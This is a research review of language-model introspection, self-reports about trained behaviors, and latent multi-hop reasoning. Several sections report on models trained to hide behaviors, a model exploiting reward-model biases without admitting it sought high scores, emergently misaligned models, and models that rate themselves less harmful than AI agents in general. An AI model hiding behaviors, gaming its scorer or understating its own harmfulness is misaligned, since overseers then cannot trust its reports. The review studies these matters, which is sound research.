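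Shenoy and colleagues then trained one additional adapter to make fine-tuned models name their own habits. They trained it across hundreds of fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a known habit. When they added the adapter to copies with habits it had not been trained on, the smallest Qwen3 model named the habit 37.7 percent of the time and the largest 77.3 percent. They also tested a version for Llama 3.3 70B on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a behavior, and it produced at least one correct description for 50 of them.

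The adapter seems to bring out information that was already in the models. Even a single vector in one layer more than doubled how often a 14-billion-parameter model described its trained behaviors. However, the adapter also produced many false reports, often of behaviors that appeared in the adapter's training data but that the model did not have.

Some omissions suggest what the models' reports depend on. Models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests could report that they complied with harmful requests, but didn't mention the encryption. The cipher names had appeared only in the users' messages, never in the replies the models learned to write. Another model had learned to exploit dozens of biases in a system that scored its replies. It reported 16 of 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported that it was trying to get high scores.

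### Self-assessments after retraining

If a self-report reflects behavior, it should change again when further training reverses the behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the models on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Both kinds of data can make a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code.

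At each stage, the researchers scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to assess themselves. Some questions asked for a choice between two traits or for a rating. In another format, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait. The results are averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Most recent training | Harmfulness of replies | Harmfulness by self-assessment |
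|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, including the originals, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79. None of the prompts contained examples of the model's harmful replies, so the models' self-assessments could not have been based on such examples.

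But the models' self-assessments don't always match their behavior. The models retrained on correct trivia were about as harmful as those trained on insecure code, but their self-ratings of harmfulness were less than half as high. Most of this gap comes from the two smaller models, whose self-ratings fell more than the harmfulness of their replies did. The harmfulness score uses the worst of ten replies to each prompt, which may exaggerate how harmful a model usually is. The gap is easier to explain if training produces the behavior and the self-description separately, since one could then fade faster than the other. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may just have learned to describe themselves as misaligned.

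### Knowledge that an observer lacks

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report exact quantities. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a condo. Each option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

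score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + … + ω₅a₅

Each *a* is the value of an attribute, and each ω is a weight that the researchers drew at random between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. Because the weights were random, the models could not guess them from common sense, and Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers used each model's choices among new options to estimate how heavily it weighted each attribute. In separate prompts, they asked the model to report these weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 before fine-tuning. Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For GPT-4o, the same kind of training also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for new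 characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained.

So a model can describe what drives its choices in far more detail than a single word like "risky". It is less clear that this knowledge is about the model itself. The weights belonged to Macbeth and 99 others, and inferring them from choices is much like inferring that an unnamed function is 3x + 2 from its outputs. A model could learn facts about Macbeth and use them both to choose and to answer questions. Plunkett and colleagues accept that the training may have produced accurate reports as a side effect, without any introspection.

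In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on the first model's actual behavior. The first model predicted its own behavior better than the second did, which suggests that it used information missing from the record of that behavior. When the researchers changed the first model's behavior through further training, it predicted the new behavior.

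The most likely explanation is self-simulation, in which a model begins computing the reply it would give and reads off the property in question. Another model can't do this as accurately. Self-simulation would provide information an observer lacks, and it would explain more readily than a stored description why the predictions follow a change in behavior. But it doesn't require knowledge of a general tendency. In the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, one of the researchers says that they don't claim anything very sophisticated is happening, and that it is easy to construct tests in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves. Singh and colleagues accept the result as evidence of privileged access, but not of introspection in their stronger sense.

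Differences between the models could also explain the advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily. One may therefore predict its own behavior better than the other model can, even without introspection.

Later comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model's behavior was as predictable to the other as to itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behavior helped others predict that behavior better than explanations by outside models did, even when those models were stronger. Some of the models could have drawn on their written reasoning, but the advantage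 also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which answer without writing out any reasoning first. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

Most of these studies gave a model a new behavior or trained it to make predictions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) mainly tested what models know about the behavior they already have. They used nine evaluations and models from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objects. The model then had to predict these rates. A high correlation between the predicted and measured rates would mean that the model knew in which subjects it abandons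 correct answers most often.

When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed them the exact test questions. But the models' predictions of how AI agents with strong capabilities would generally behave matched their own behavior at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behavior better still, at 0.35. The frontier models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

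In some of these tests, the models may have behaved too similarly for there to be much for each to know about itself. On exam questions, for instance, they mostly found the same subjects difficult. But in tests of how they follow policies while carrying out tasks, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, and the models still predicted their own behavior poorly. Blandfort and Pawar did find that a model's predictions added a little information beyond the average behavior of the other models, but this could reflect a better reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge.

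The models consistently predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had only a description of the situation. A model's statement that it would not lie under pressure is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models became better at predicting the kind of behavior in the records, but the training also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning. The improvement did not transfer broadly to other evaluations.

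They suggest that Binder and colleagues had more success because a property of one reply is represented in the forward pass that produces it, so training can connect that representation to an answer. On their account, how often a model gives way across hundreds of conversations follows from the weights but isn't represented in any single forward pass, so fine-tuning can only store it as a separate fact.

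The way the models acquired their tendencies may also explain why Bozoukov and colleagues' models did so much better than Blandfort and Pawar's, though this is a conjecture. A steering vector for risk is present in the activations whenever the model answers, including when the question is about the model itself. A tendency acquired gradually over the whole of training may have no such representation that the model can use when asked about itself.

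## When a stored fact counts as active in thought

Most people who believe that Paris is in France still believe it while they sleep. Philosophers call a belief dispositional while it is stored and occurrent while the person is thinking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* entry, an adult can think about only a few of their many beliefs at once, so nearly all beliefs are dispositional nearly all the time.

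As a first approximation, what a language model's weights store is dispositional, and what its activations represent is occurrent. But a forward pass produces many activations, and this mapping doesn't specify which of them, if any, amount to the model having a particular fact in mind. Nor does it settle whether a stored fact has to appear in the activations at all before it can affect an answer.

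### Beliefs and dispositions to believe

Someone who has never wondered whether giraffes are taller than mailboxes will say yes at once if asked. Robert Audi argued in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) that such a person had only a disposition to believe this, meaning a readiness to form a belief that doesn't exist yet. A dispositional belief already exists and only has to be retrieved. The answer may come equally fast in both cases, but only a belief that the person already held can explain what they did before they were asked.

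Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on distances to City 50337, a code name for Paris. Suppose no one has yet asked the trained model which city this is. If its weights hold only something like the distances, and it would work out the location when asked, it has a disposition to believe that City 50337 is Paris. If training has already tied the code name to Paris, it has a dispositional belief, or the nearest thing to one that a language model can have. GPT-3.5 could not infer the city from distances in its prompt, which favors the dispositional belief.

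The same model probably works out what people eat in City 50337 only when the question comes up. It can therefore hold a belief while being only disposed to form the beliefs that follow from it.

Some philosophers care less about what is stored. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) favors an account on which to believe something is just to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. In an example borrowed from Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin is disposed to tell others so, agree when they say it, and skate warily. Someone with only some of the relevant dispositions is in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel's main case is a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not.

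Slocum and colleagues' model also seems to be in between believing and not believing, since it used a false law of gravity in some tasks and rejected it in others. But on this account, a model believes something if it behaves in the right ways, regardless of how it produces its answers, so we can't use the account to tell whether the fact is active during a forward pass.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

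Kirsh (2009) explains in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit* that cognitive psychologists call knowledge explicit when a person can put it into words. Philosophers of computation instead use "explicit" to describe the form in which a system holds information, whether or not the system can report it.

Daniel Dennett set out the main ways a system can hold information in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). Information is explicit if a physical structure in the right place in the system expresses it, that structure belongs to a set of meaningful elements, and some mechanism can read the structure. Information is implicit if it follows logically from something explicit, as all theorems of geometry, even unproved ones, follow from the axioms. It is potentially explicit if the system could derive it. It is tacit if it is built into the way the system works. Dennett credits Ryle with seeing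 that every system needs some tacit know-how, because a system that had to consult a rule before each step would need another rule for consulting that one, and so on without end.

*A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) illustrates these categories with a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The symbols on the tape are explicit. Symbols the machine could write but hasn't are potentially explicit, and have no effect until it writes them. The construction of the part that reads and writes is tacit.

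Dennett also allowed for tacit information that a system has only while it is in a particular state. For example, if a washing machine can't start spinning until it has drained, its spinning state carries the information that the water is gone, although no part of the machine records this. A language model's activations might similarly carry a stored fact by depending on it, without any part of them representing it.

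Kirsh's *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) proposed judging how explicit information is by how readily a system can use it. Roughly, information is explicit if the system can access it in constant time, meaning the work doesn't grow with the size of the problem. For example, a written number makes its evenness explicit, because the last digit shows it however long the number is. Its divisibility by 7 isn't explicit, because checking it takes longer the more digits the number has.

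Taken literally, this test is too easy for language models to pass. Every forward pass runs through the same number of layers, so a model takes about as long to infer a one-token answer as to recall one. A better measure might be how much further processing the information needs. Information that the next layer can extract with one simple operation is more explicit than information that takes ten layers to extract. Mehri and Schütze measured something close to this when they tested how easily a simple readout could extract a place's continent.

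### Whether a network has separate beliefs

Asking whether a fact guided an answer assumes that the fact is separate enough from everything else stored in the network to have its own effects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that facts in some neural networks are not this separate.

They start from the ordinary view that beliefs are separate states, each with its own content, which cause behavior. Because beliefs are separate, a man can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief can also be active on one occasion and idle on another. In their example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either fact is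 enough to show that the butler is lying. On the ordinary view, Clouseau inferred the lie from one fact or from both, and there is a definite answer as to which.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a tiny network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. The network learned them all and also correctly judged that cats have legs, which was not in its training data. In Audi's terms, it presumably had only a disposition to believe this. No connection in the network encodes only one proposition, and every answer depends on many connections. They trained another network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the belief about eggs.

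Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition caused a particular answer. If human memory works the same way, they argue, then beliefs as common sense understands them don't exist. They defend only this conditional claim and take no position on whether memory works that way.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Different training runs can produce quite different weights that have the same effect. For example, Wang and colleagues' vectors for the same hidden function were dissimilar. Two networks could therefore differ throughout their weights and still use a proposition in the same way.

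Other replies concern what everyday psychology assumes. Bogdan denies that it assumes any specific internal design for the mind, in which case no discovery about that design could refute it. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that the ordinary view of belief need not be false even if neural networks fail to vindicate it, just as tables and chairs exist even though quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary view of objects.

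Ramsey and colleagues themselves consider the reply that matters most for language models, which is that a stored belief might be a disposition to produce a certain pattern of activation. The belief would become occurrent, or active in thought, when the network produces that pattern. They object that these dispositions can't be separated. In their view, when the network responds to "Dogs have fur", there is no way to tell whether its disposition to respond differently to "Cats have fur" played a part.

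This argument is convincing for a network with one hidden layer, which takes in a complete proposition and labels it true or false. But a language model has dozens of layers. While reaching a conclusion about the butler, it could produce a pattern that represents the closed hotel, and an experimenter could check whether the pattern appeared and whether the conclusion depended on it. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their argument would be seriously undermined if networks contained a hidden code with a separate state for each proposition, but they say their critics must show that this is likely.

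Fine-tuning experiments give mixed evidence on how separate stored facts are. Researchers can add or remove Wang and colleagues' vector for a hidden city without changing the rest of the model, much as the man lost only his memory of the keys. But Wang and colleagues guaranteed this separation by freezing all the other weights. When Nutter and colleagues implanted facts by ordinary fine-tuning, the model also became far more likely to describe Harry Potter as real.

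### Weights that act without becoming explicit

O'Brien and Opie agree that a network stores its knowledge all together in the weights, but when the network responds to an input, its activation settles into a stable pattern. They count each stable pattern as explicit because it is a distinct physical structure with a single content. They propose that conscious experience is identical to the stable patterns in the brain's networks. On their theory, a representation is conscious because of what it is, whereas most rival theories explain consciousness by what the rest of the system does with the representation. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to broadcasting information widely in the brain.

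The theory's account of unconscious information is more useful here. In a Turing machine, information that the machine could write down but hasn't has no effect on what it does. In a neural network, the weights that let it produce a pattern also determine how it processes its inputs. O'Brien and Opie infer that stored information can have effects without becoming explicit, and that the distinction between potentially explicit and tacit information doesn't hold for networks. If so, a fact could guide an answer even if no state in the forward pass represents it.

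Their theory of consciousness doesn't apply to language models. They deny that a digital simulation of a network has stable patterns of activation, because it only describes those patterns in numbers, and they compare it to a simulated hurricane. A standard forward pass also doesn't settle into a stable pattern, because each layer computes its output once and passes it on.

Several commentaries published with the article dispute the distinction between activations and weights. Jennifer Church asks why information in the weights doesn't count as explicit whenever the network is using it. Hugh Clapin argues that it already meets Dennett's definition, since the weights are a physical structure in the right place and the network "reads" them each time it processes an input. A recording of an orchestra represents the music explicitly even though it mixes all the instruments together. Clapin thinks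 the important difference is that more parts of a system can use information in the activations than information in the weights. That makes explicitness depend on use, as Kirsh proposed. Schröder (1999), in *What has consciousness to do with explicit representations and stable activation vectors?*, also holds that explicitness depends on processing as well as structure.

Others reject the link with consciousness. Velmans (1999) argues in *Neural activation, information, and phenomenal consciousness* that unconscious representations can be well formed and causally active. Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez note that the light receptors of the eye can hold stable patterns that we seem unable to become aware of. They add that in many network models, later stages start processing before earlier ones have settled, so unstable patterns have effects too. Dennett and Chris Westbury ask why a stable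 pattern that did nothing to guide behavior should be part of experience.

These objections make it hard to identify an explicit state by its form alone, because whether a pattern of activation represents Paris depends at least partly on what later layers do with it. None of them refutes the claim that stored information can affect what a model does without becoming explicit.

### Three ways a stored fact can guide an answer

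Suppose a model has learned that City 50337 is Paris, and it answers "France" when asked which country City 50337 is in. The stored fact could have led to this answer in three ways.

Under the token hypothesis, the forward pass produces a state that represents Paris, and later layers use it to arrive at France. Philosophers say that a content is tokened when a particular state realizes it at a particular time, as a word is tokened each time someone writes it down. The content is then occurrent in the computational sense, which doesn't imply that the model is conscious of it.

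On the direct-mapping hypothesis, the fact would be tacit. The weights would still store the city's identity in a form that helps answer many questions, but no state between the code name and the answer would represent Paris. The code name might cause many small changes across the network that each make some French answers a little more likely and combine only in the output.

On the compilation hypothesis, the weights come to link City 50337 directly to France during training, and the model later recalls this link without using the fact about Paris. Similarly, Clouseau might have worked out last week that the butler was lying and now remember it. In Audi's terms, the model would have a dispositional belief about which country the city is in, not just a disposition to form one.

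The hypotheses make different predictions about what researchers should find in the activations, and about what happens when they change an activation or a stored fact:

| Hypothesis | Reading the activations | Replacing a state for Paris with one for Tokyo | Later training on a changed fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Paris appears before France | The answer becomes Japan | Dependent answers change too |
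| Direct mapping | No state for Paris recurs across questions | There is no such state to replace | Dependent answers change only as far as they share weights |
| Compilation | France can appear without Paris | Little or no effect, even if Paris is decodable | The old answer survives |

Countries rarely change, so Pangolin is a better example for the last column. Suppose a model that has learned the original facts is then trained on documents stating that Pangolin has switched to French. If the model relies on Pangolin to connect Latent AI to a language, it should answer in French when acting as Latent AI's assistant. If it uses a compiled link from Latent AI to German, it should keep answering in German. Further training can disturb unrelated knowledge, so the experiment would need a comparison with another invented company whose chatbot still answers in German.

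More than one hypothesis can be true of the same model. It may use compiled answers for common questions and work out the rest. Several routes may also contribute to one answer, and replacing a state would then only partly shift the answer. Direct mapping is the hardest hypothesis to establish because it mainly predicts that researchers will fail to find something, which could also happen if they looked in the wrong place.

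### What decoding and intervention can show

Information is decodable if a separate readout, such as a classifier, can recover it from the activations. Information can be decodable even when the model doesn't have the knowledge. The code 50337 is in the prompt, so the activations identify it from the start. A classifier trained on activations labeled with the right cities could learn from those labels that this code goes with Paris. It would then succeed even on a model that had never been fine-tuned.

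A better test is to train the classifier only on ordinary mentions of Paris and other cities, then apply it to the code name. If it outputs "Paris", the model must represent the code name somewhat as it represents the city. But later layers might not use this information. The code name could activate the model's representation of Paris while the answer about the country comes from a compiled link.

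Failing to decode a fact from a model's activations also doesn't settle whether the fact is active, because later layers may easily use a pattern that a simple classifier misses. Dennett and Westbury argue that whether a pattern is stable depends partly on the system that samples it, and the same seems true of whether it is readable.

Interventions test more directly whether the model uses a representation. The experimenter records the model's activations for a prompt about Tokyo. Then, while the model processes a similar prompt about Paris, the experimenter replaces the state that seems to represent Paris with the corresponding one from the Tokyo prompt. If the answer changes from France to Japan, later layers use that state as information about which city the prompt is about. It matters that Japan is the correct answer for Tokyo. Deleting the state and getting a wrong answer would be much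 weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage cause wrong answers.

An intervention can still mislead about what a state represents. For example, much of the information in Jang, Kim and Lee's replacement state was about how to answer rather than which capital to name. An inserted state may also affect the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. The evidence for a token is therefore strongest when a readout trained on ordinary text finds Paris in the unaltered forward pass, and replacing that same state changes the answers to several kinds of question, about food, language and the country.

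### A vector that is always present

The steering vectors that Wang and colleagues trained are hard to classify as either stored or active. The vector that makes Gemma favor risky options is part of the activations every time the model answers, so it seems to be occurrent. But adding the vector is equivalent to changing a bias. Ramsey and colleagues hold that a network stores knowledge in its biases as well as its connection weights, so the vector also counts as stored.

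There is a reasonable case for calling the vector a tokened belief. Later layers use it, and a different vector in the same place would have had different effects, so it comes close to meeting Dennett's definition of an explicit representation. The logit lens translated one such vector into words such as "cautious". But anyone with the vector can do this without running the model, so the translation isn't evidence of what the model represents at a particular moment.

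The main argument against counting the vector as active in thought is that it is the same for every prompt. It therefore gives later layers no information about the current prompt, even when it happens to suit that prompt. The vector does differ between a model trained toward risk and one trained toward safety, but that difference is informative only to someone comparing the two models. On this view, the vector is a standing bias, like the caution of a person who doesn't think about caution all day but is influenced by it when a risk comes up. The occurrent state is whatever later layers compute from the vector and the prompt together, such as a preference for the gamble on offer.

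But a state can always be present and only sometimes be active. Ramsey and colleagues expect a belief to play a part in some episodes and none in others. A constant vector could meet that condition if it affects later layers when the prompt offers a choice but not when the user wants a poem. Its effects can vary in this way. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with a trigger, the same vector led to risky or safe choices depending on the prompt.

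The vectors for hidden cities are better candidates for tokened content. The researchers added them only at the code name, so they are present only when the code name appears, just as the activations for "Paris" are present only when that word appears. If later layers turn such a vector into the same state they form when the model reads the city's name, there is little reason to deny that the city is tokened.

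The adapter trained on distances to Tokyo is a harder case, since it pushed the activations along nearly the same line even on the Trafalgar passage. If that push alone represented Tokyo, the thought of Tokyo would have been active while the model processed a passage about Nelson. One could test this by asking the model to name any city, without mentioning the code name. If it names Tokyo more often than it did before training, the push probably represents some of the content by itself. If Tokyo comes up only when the prompt includes the code name, the push is better described as a bias that produces the thought of Tokyo in combination with the right prompt.

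## Combining two stored facts without writing anything down

A model's use of a stored fact is easiest to observe when that fact is required to reach another one. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to connect the song to John Lennon, and Lennon to Yoko Ono. This is a two-hop question, and Lennon is its bridge entity, the unstated link between the two facts. If the token hypothesis is right, the forward pass should produce a state that represents Lennon, and the answer should depend on that state.

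A correct answer doesn't show that the model combined two stored facts. Plenty of web pages mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model may have memorized an association between them and never use Lennon. It may also guess, since "the United States" will often be right when the question asks which country hosted an event.

### Screening out memorized answers

To exclude such shortcuts, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, kept only questions whose first and last terms never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from public training data. They asked each question again with the specific person or place removed. If a model still named the right Olympic host country when the question said only "the person", they didn't count its success on the full question. They also didn't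 count replies in which the model wrote down the bridge entity first.

This left 7,232 questions. The researchers scored each of 41 models only on questions for which it knew both facts. Without writing out any reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4 percent of these correctly and GPT-4o 7.6 percent. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it scored 92.8 percent.

Scores varied widely with the type of bridge. When the bridge was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6 percent and GPT-4o 84.5 percent. When it was a year, they scored 6.7 and 5.7 percent. The averages are low mostly because the bridge was a year in 6,975 questions and a country in only 166.

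Yang and colleagues suspect that countries are easier because models more often read several facts about a country together. Alternatively, a university's name may make everything connected with its country slightly more likely, including the anthem, without any single internal state representing the country. The screening can't exclude this, because it only removes cases where a single document contains both terms.

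The screening makes a large difference, though. The models scored about three times as high on a similar set of questions without it. In an older test set that other researchers had used, the first and last terms of 85 percent of the questions appeared together in at least one document of a single public corpus.

The clearest evidence comes from OLMo 7B, whose entire training data is public. Yang and colleagues tested 557 versions of the model saved during training. The model learned both separate facts for 110 questions that passed the screening, and it answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point. For 12 of those 13, it could state the separate facts before it could combine them. No training passage had contained both the first term and the answer.

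### New facts that models fail to combine

Nobody outside the companies can search all of a commercial model's training data, so Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented the facts they used in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Each of their 693 chains links a character to a spouse, and the spouse to a city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. For 450 chains, the fine-tuning data included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the models then had to name the city where the first character's spouse was born.

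Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and did well when they wrote out the steps, but they performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers could measure the probability of the correct city in two of the models. Both gave it about the same probability as the answer to some other question, so there was no sign of even a weak link between the two facts. The 2023 question about Latent AI's assistant, which models seldom got right, also required combining two new facts.

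One possible reason is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order. If layer 20 holds the fact about Russ and layer 10 holds the fact about Hay, the computation has already passed layer 10 by the time it reaches Hay. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so order can't explain a complete failure. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first facts into the early layers of Llama and the second facts into later ones, and the model still failed. They also tried rewarding the model during training for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

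Models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document can learn to link them directly.

The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, for example that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that person's favorite language. They used 17 sets of invented facts, covering countries of birth and other subjects. The models recalled the invented facts almost perfectly and about 65 percent of the real ones. They answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions without writing anything down, well above chance. No document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined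 the facts itself. Feng and colleagues' questions about John Doe's city also paired an invented fact with a real one.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that models struggle to combine two invented facts because the bridge entity has a different role in each. The sentence "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to start from "Hay" as an input. In a two-hop question, the internal state the model forms to output "Hay" has to serve as the input for the second fact, and nothing in training has made it suitable for that. Chain of thought solves this problem because the model writes the name down and then reads it as input. The hypothesis resembles the explanation of the reversal curse.

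The researchers admit that this doesn't explain why one real fact is enough to make the difference. A plausible guess is that, unlike Hay, which appeared in only two facts, Scala appeared in thousands of contexts in the model's training data, as the answer to some questions and the subject of others, so the model formed one representation that serves both purposes.

### Newer models and filler tokens

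The models in these experiments are from 2024 or earlier, and later ones are considerably better. Part of the improvement comes from filler tokens, meaningless text such as dots or a count from 1 to 300 placed between the question and the answer. Filler contains no reasoning, but the network computes activations for each token, so it can do more computation before it answers. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45 to 51 percent. Models released before 2024 did not benefit from it.

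Greenblatt then tested models on chains of real facts. Many of the questions begin with a fact whose answer is a number and use that number to find something unrelated. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" leads through 86 to radon. Three-hop questions add another step, such as asking for the birth year of the actor who won an award in the resulting year. It's unlikely that any document links Tesla to radon for this reason, and always giving the most common answer would succeed less than 5 percent of the time. The results are percentages of correct answers:

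| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 scored 9.7 percent on questions with two hops and 3.9 percent on those with three. No model did much better than chance with four. In many of these questions, the bridge is a number that stands for a year, the type of bridge GPT-4o failed on.

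The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of the model's answer and counted as wrong any response that came back with reasoning. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did well on some of a selection of problems that Sol did badly on and failed on others, with no reasoning tokens recorded. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured a wider range of abilities, using 43 benchmarks and 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. Without chain of thought, GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent success rate on questions that take a person about three minutes. The length of questions that the best models answer at that rate has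 doubled roughly every year since 2019. With chain of thought, it has grown about twice as fast since GPT-4.

For strong models, the main difficulty seems to be retrieving the facts from the weights. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than three quarters of the four-hop questions. But smaller models can fail even when the facts are in the prompt. In November 2026, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* reported on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and stated which other people were born in the same years, and the model had to give the birth year of one of these others. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers were right about 50 percent of the time, and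 most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

### Finding the bridge entity in the activations

The behavioral tests show that models sometimes combine facts, but not that they represent the bridge entity while doing so. In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for this representation in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of Wonder's name. They then replaced the song with another, such as "Thriller", and checked whether that token had been more probable with the original song.

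At the layer where the effect was strongest, Wonder, or the equivalent bridge entity in other prompts, was more probable with the right song in 71 percent of cases for the smallest model and 78 percent for the largest, compared with 50 percent by chance. The bridge entity is therefore often decodable, but the model might not use it.

The researchers therefore changed the activations. Let *x* be the activation vector at that point and R(x) the log probability of the bridge entity. The gradient ∇R(x) is the direction in which a small change to *x* raises R fastest, so they moved *x* slightly that way:

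x′ = x + α∇R(x)

If the model uses the bridge entity, this should make its answer more like the one it gives to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in at most 61 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the size of the model, and the largest model did no better than the others. Any shift toward that answer counted, however small. On average, then, the evidence that the models used the bridge entity is modest. For a few types of question, such as who leads the country with a certain anthem, the figure was over 80 percent in all three models.

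Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes, a method that can find an entity in early layers, where the logit lens often shows nothing recognizable. It takes an activation vector from the two-hop question and inserts it into another prompt, in place of the last word in a list of names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". If the model then continues the text by describing John Lennon, the vector contained information about Lennon.

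Across six models, Biran and colleagues could decode the bridge entity at the end of its description in 41 to 78 percent of cases. They could usually decode the answer in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17, which is the order the token hypothesis predicts. Yang and colleagues used the same method on Mistral 7B and found the bridge entity more often in questions about countries than in questions about years, which fits the fact that models answer the country questions better.

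### Too late, or in the wrong form

Biran and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong although it had both facts stored. They could often still decode the bridge entity. They propose that the model sometimes computes it too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second hop.

To test this, researchers copied an activation vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, then continued the forward pass from there. This back-patching lets the model process the vector again with layers it has already passed. In up to 66 percent of the failed cases, at least one back-patch produced the right answer.

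The result shows that the activations often contained what the model needed and that earlier layers could use it. It is weaker evidence about how often lateness causes failure, because only one combination of layers had to work, out of nearly 500 in a model with 32 layers. Evidence from the timing of the bridge entity is also inconclusive. In four of the six models, the entity appeared later on average in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

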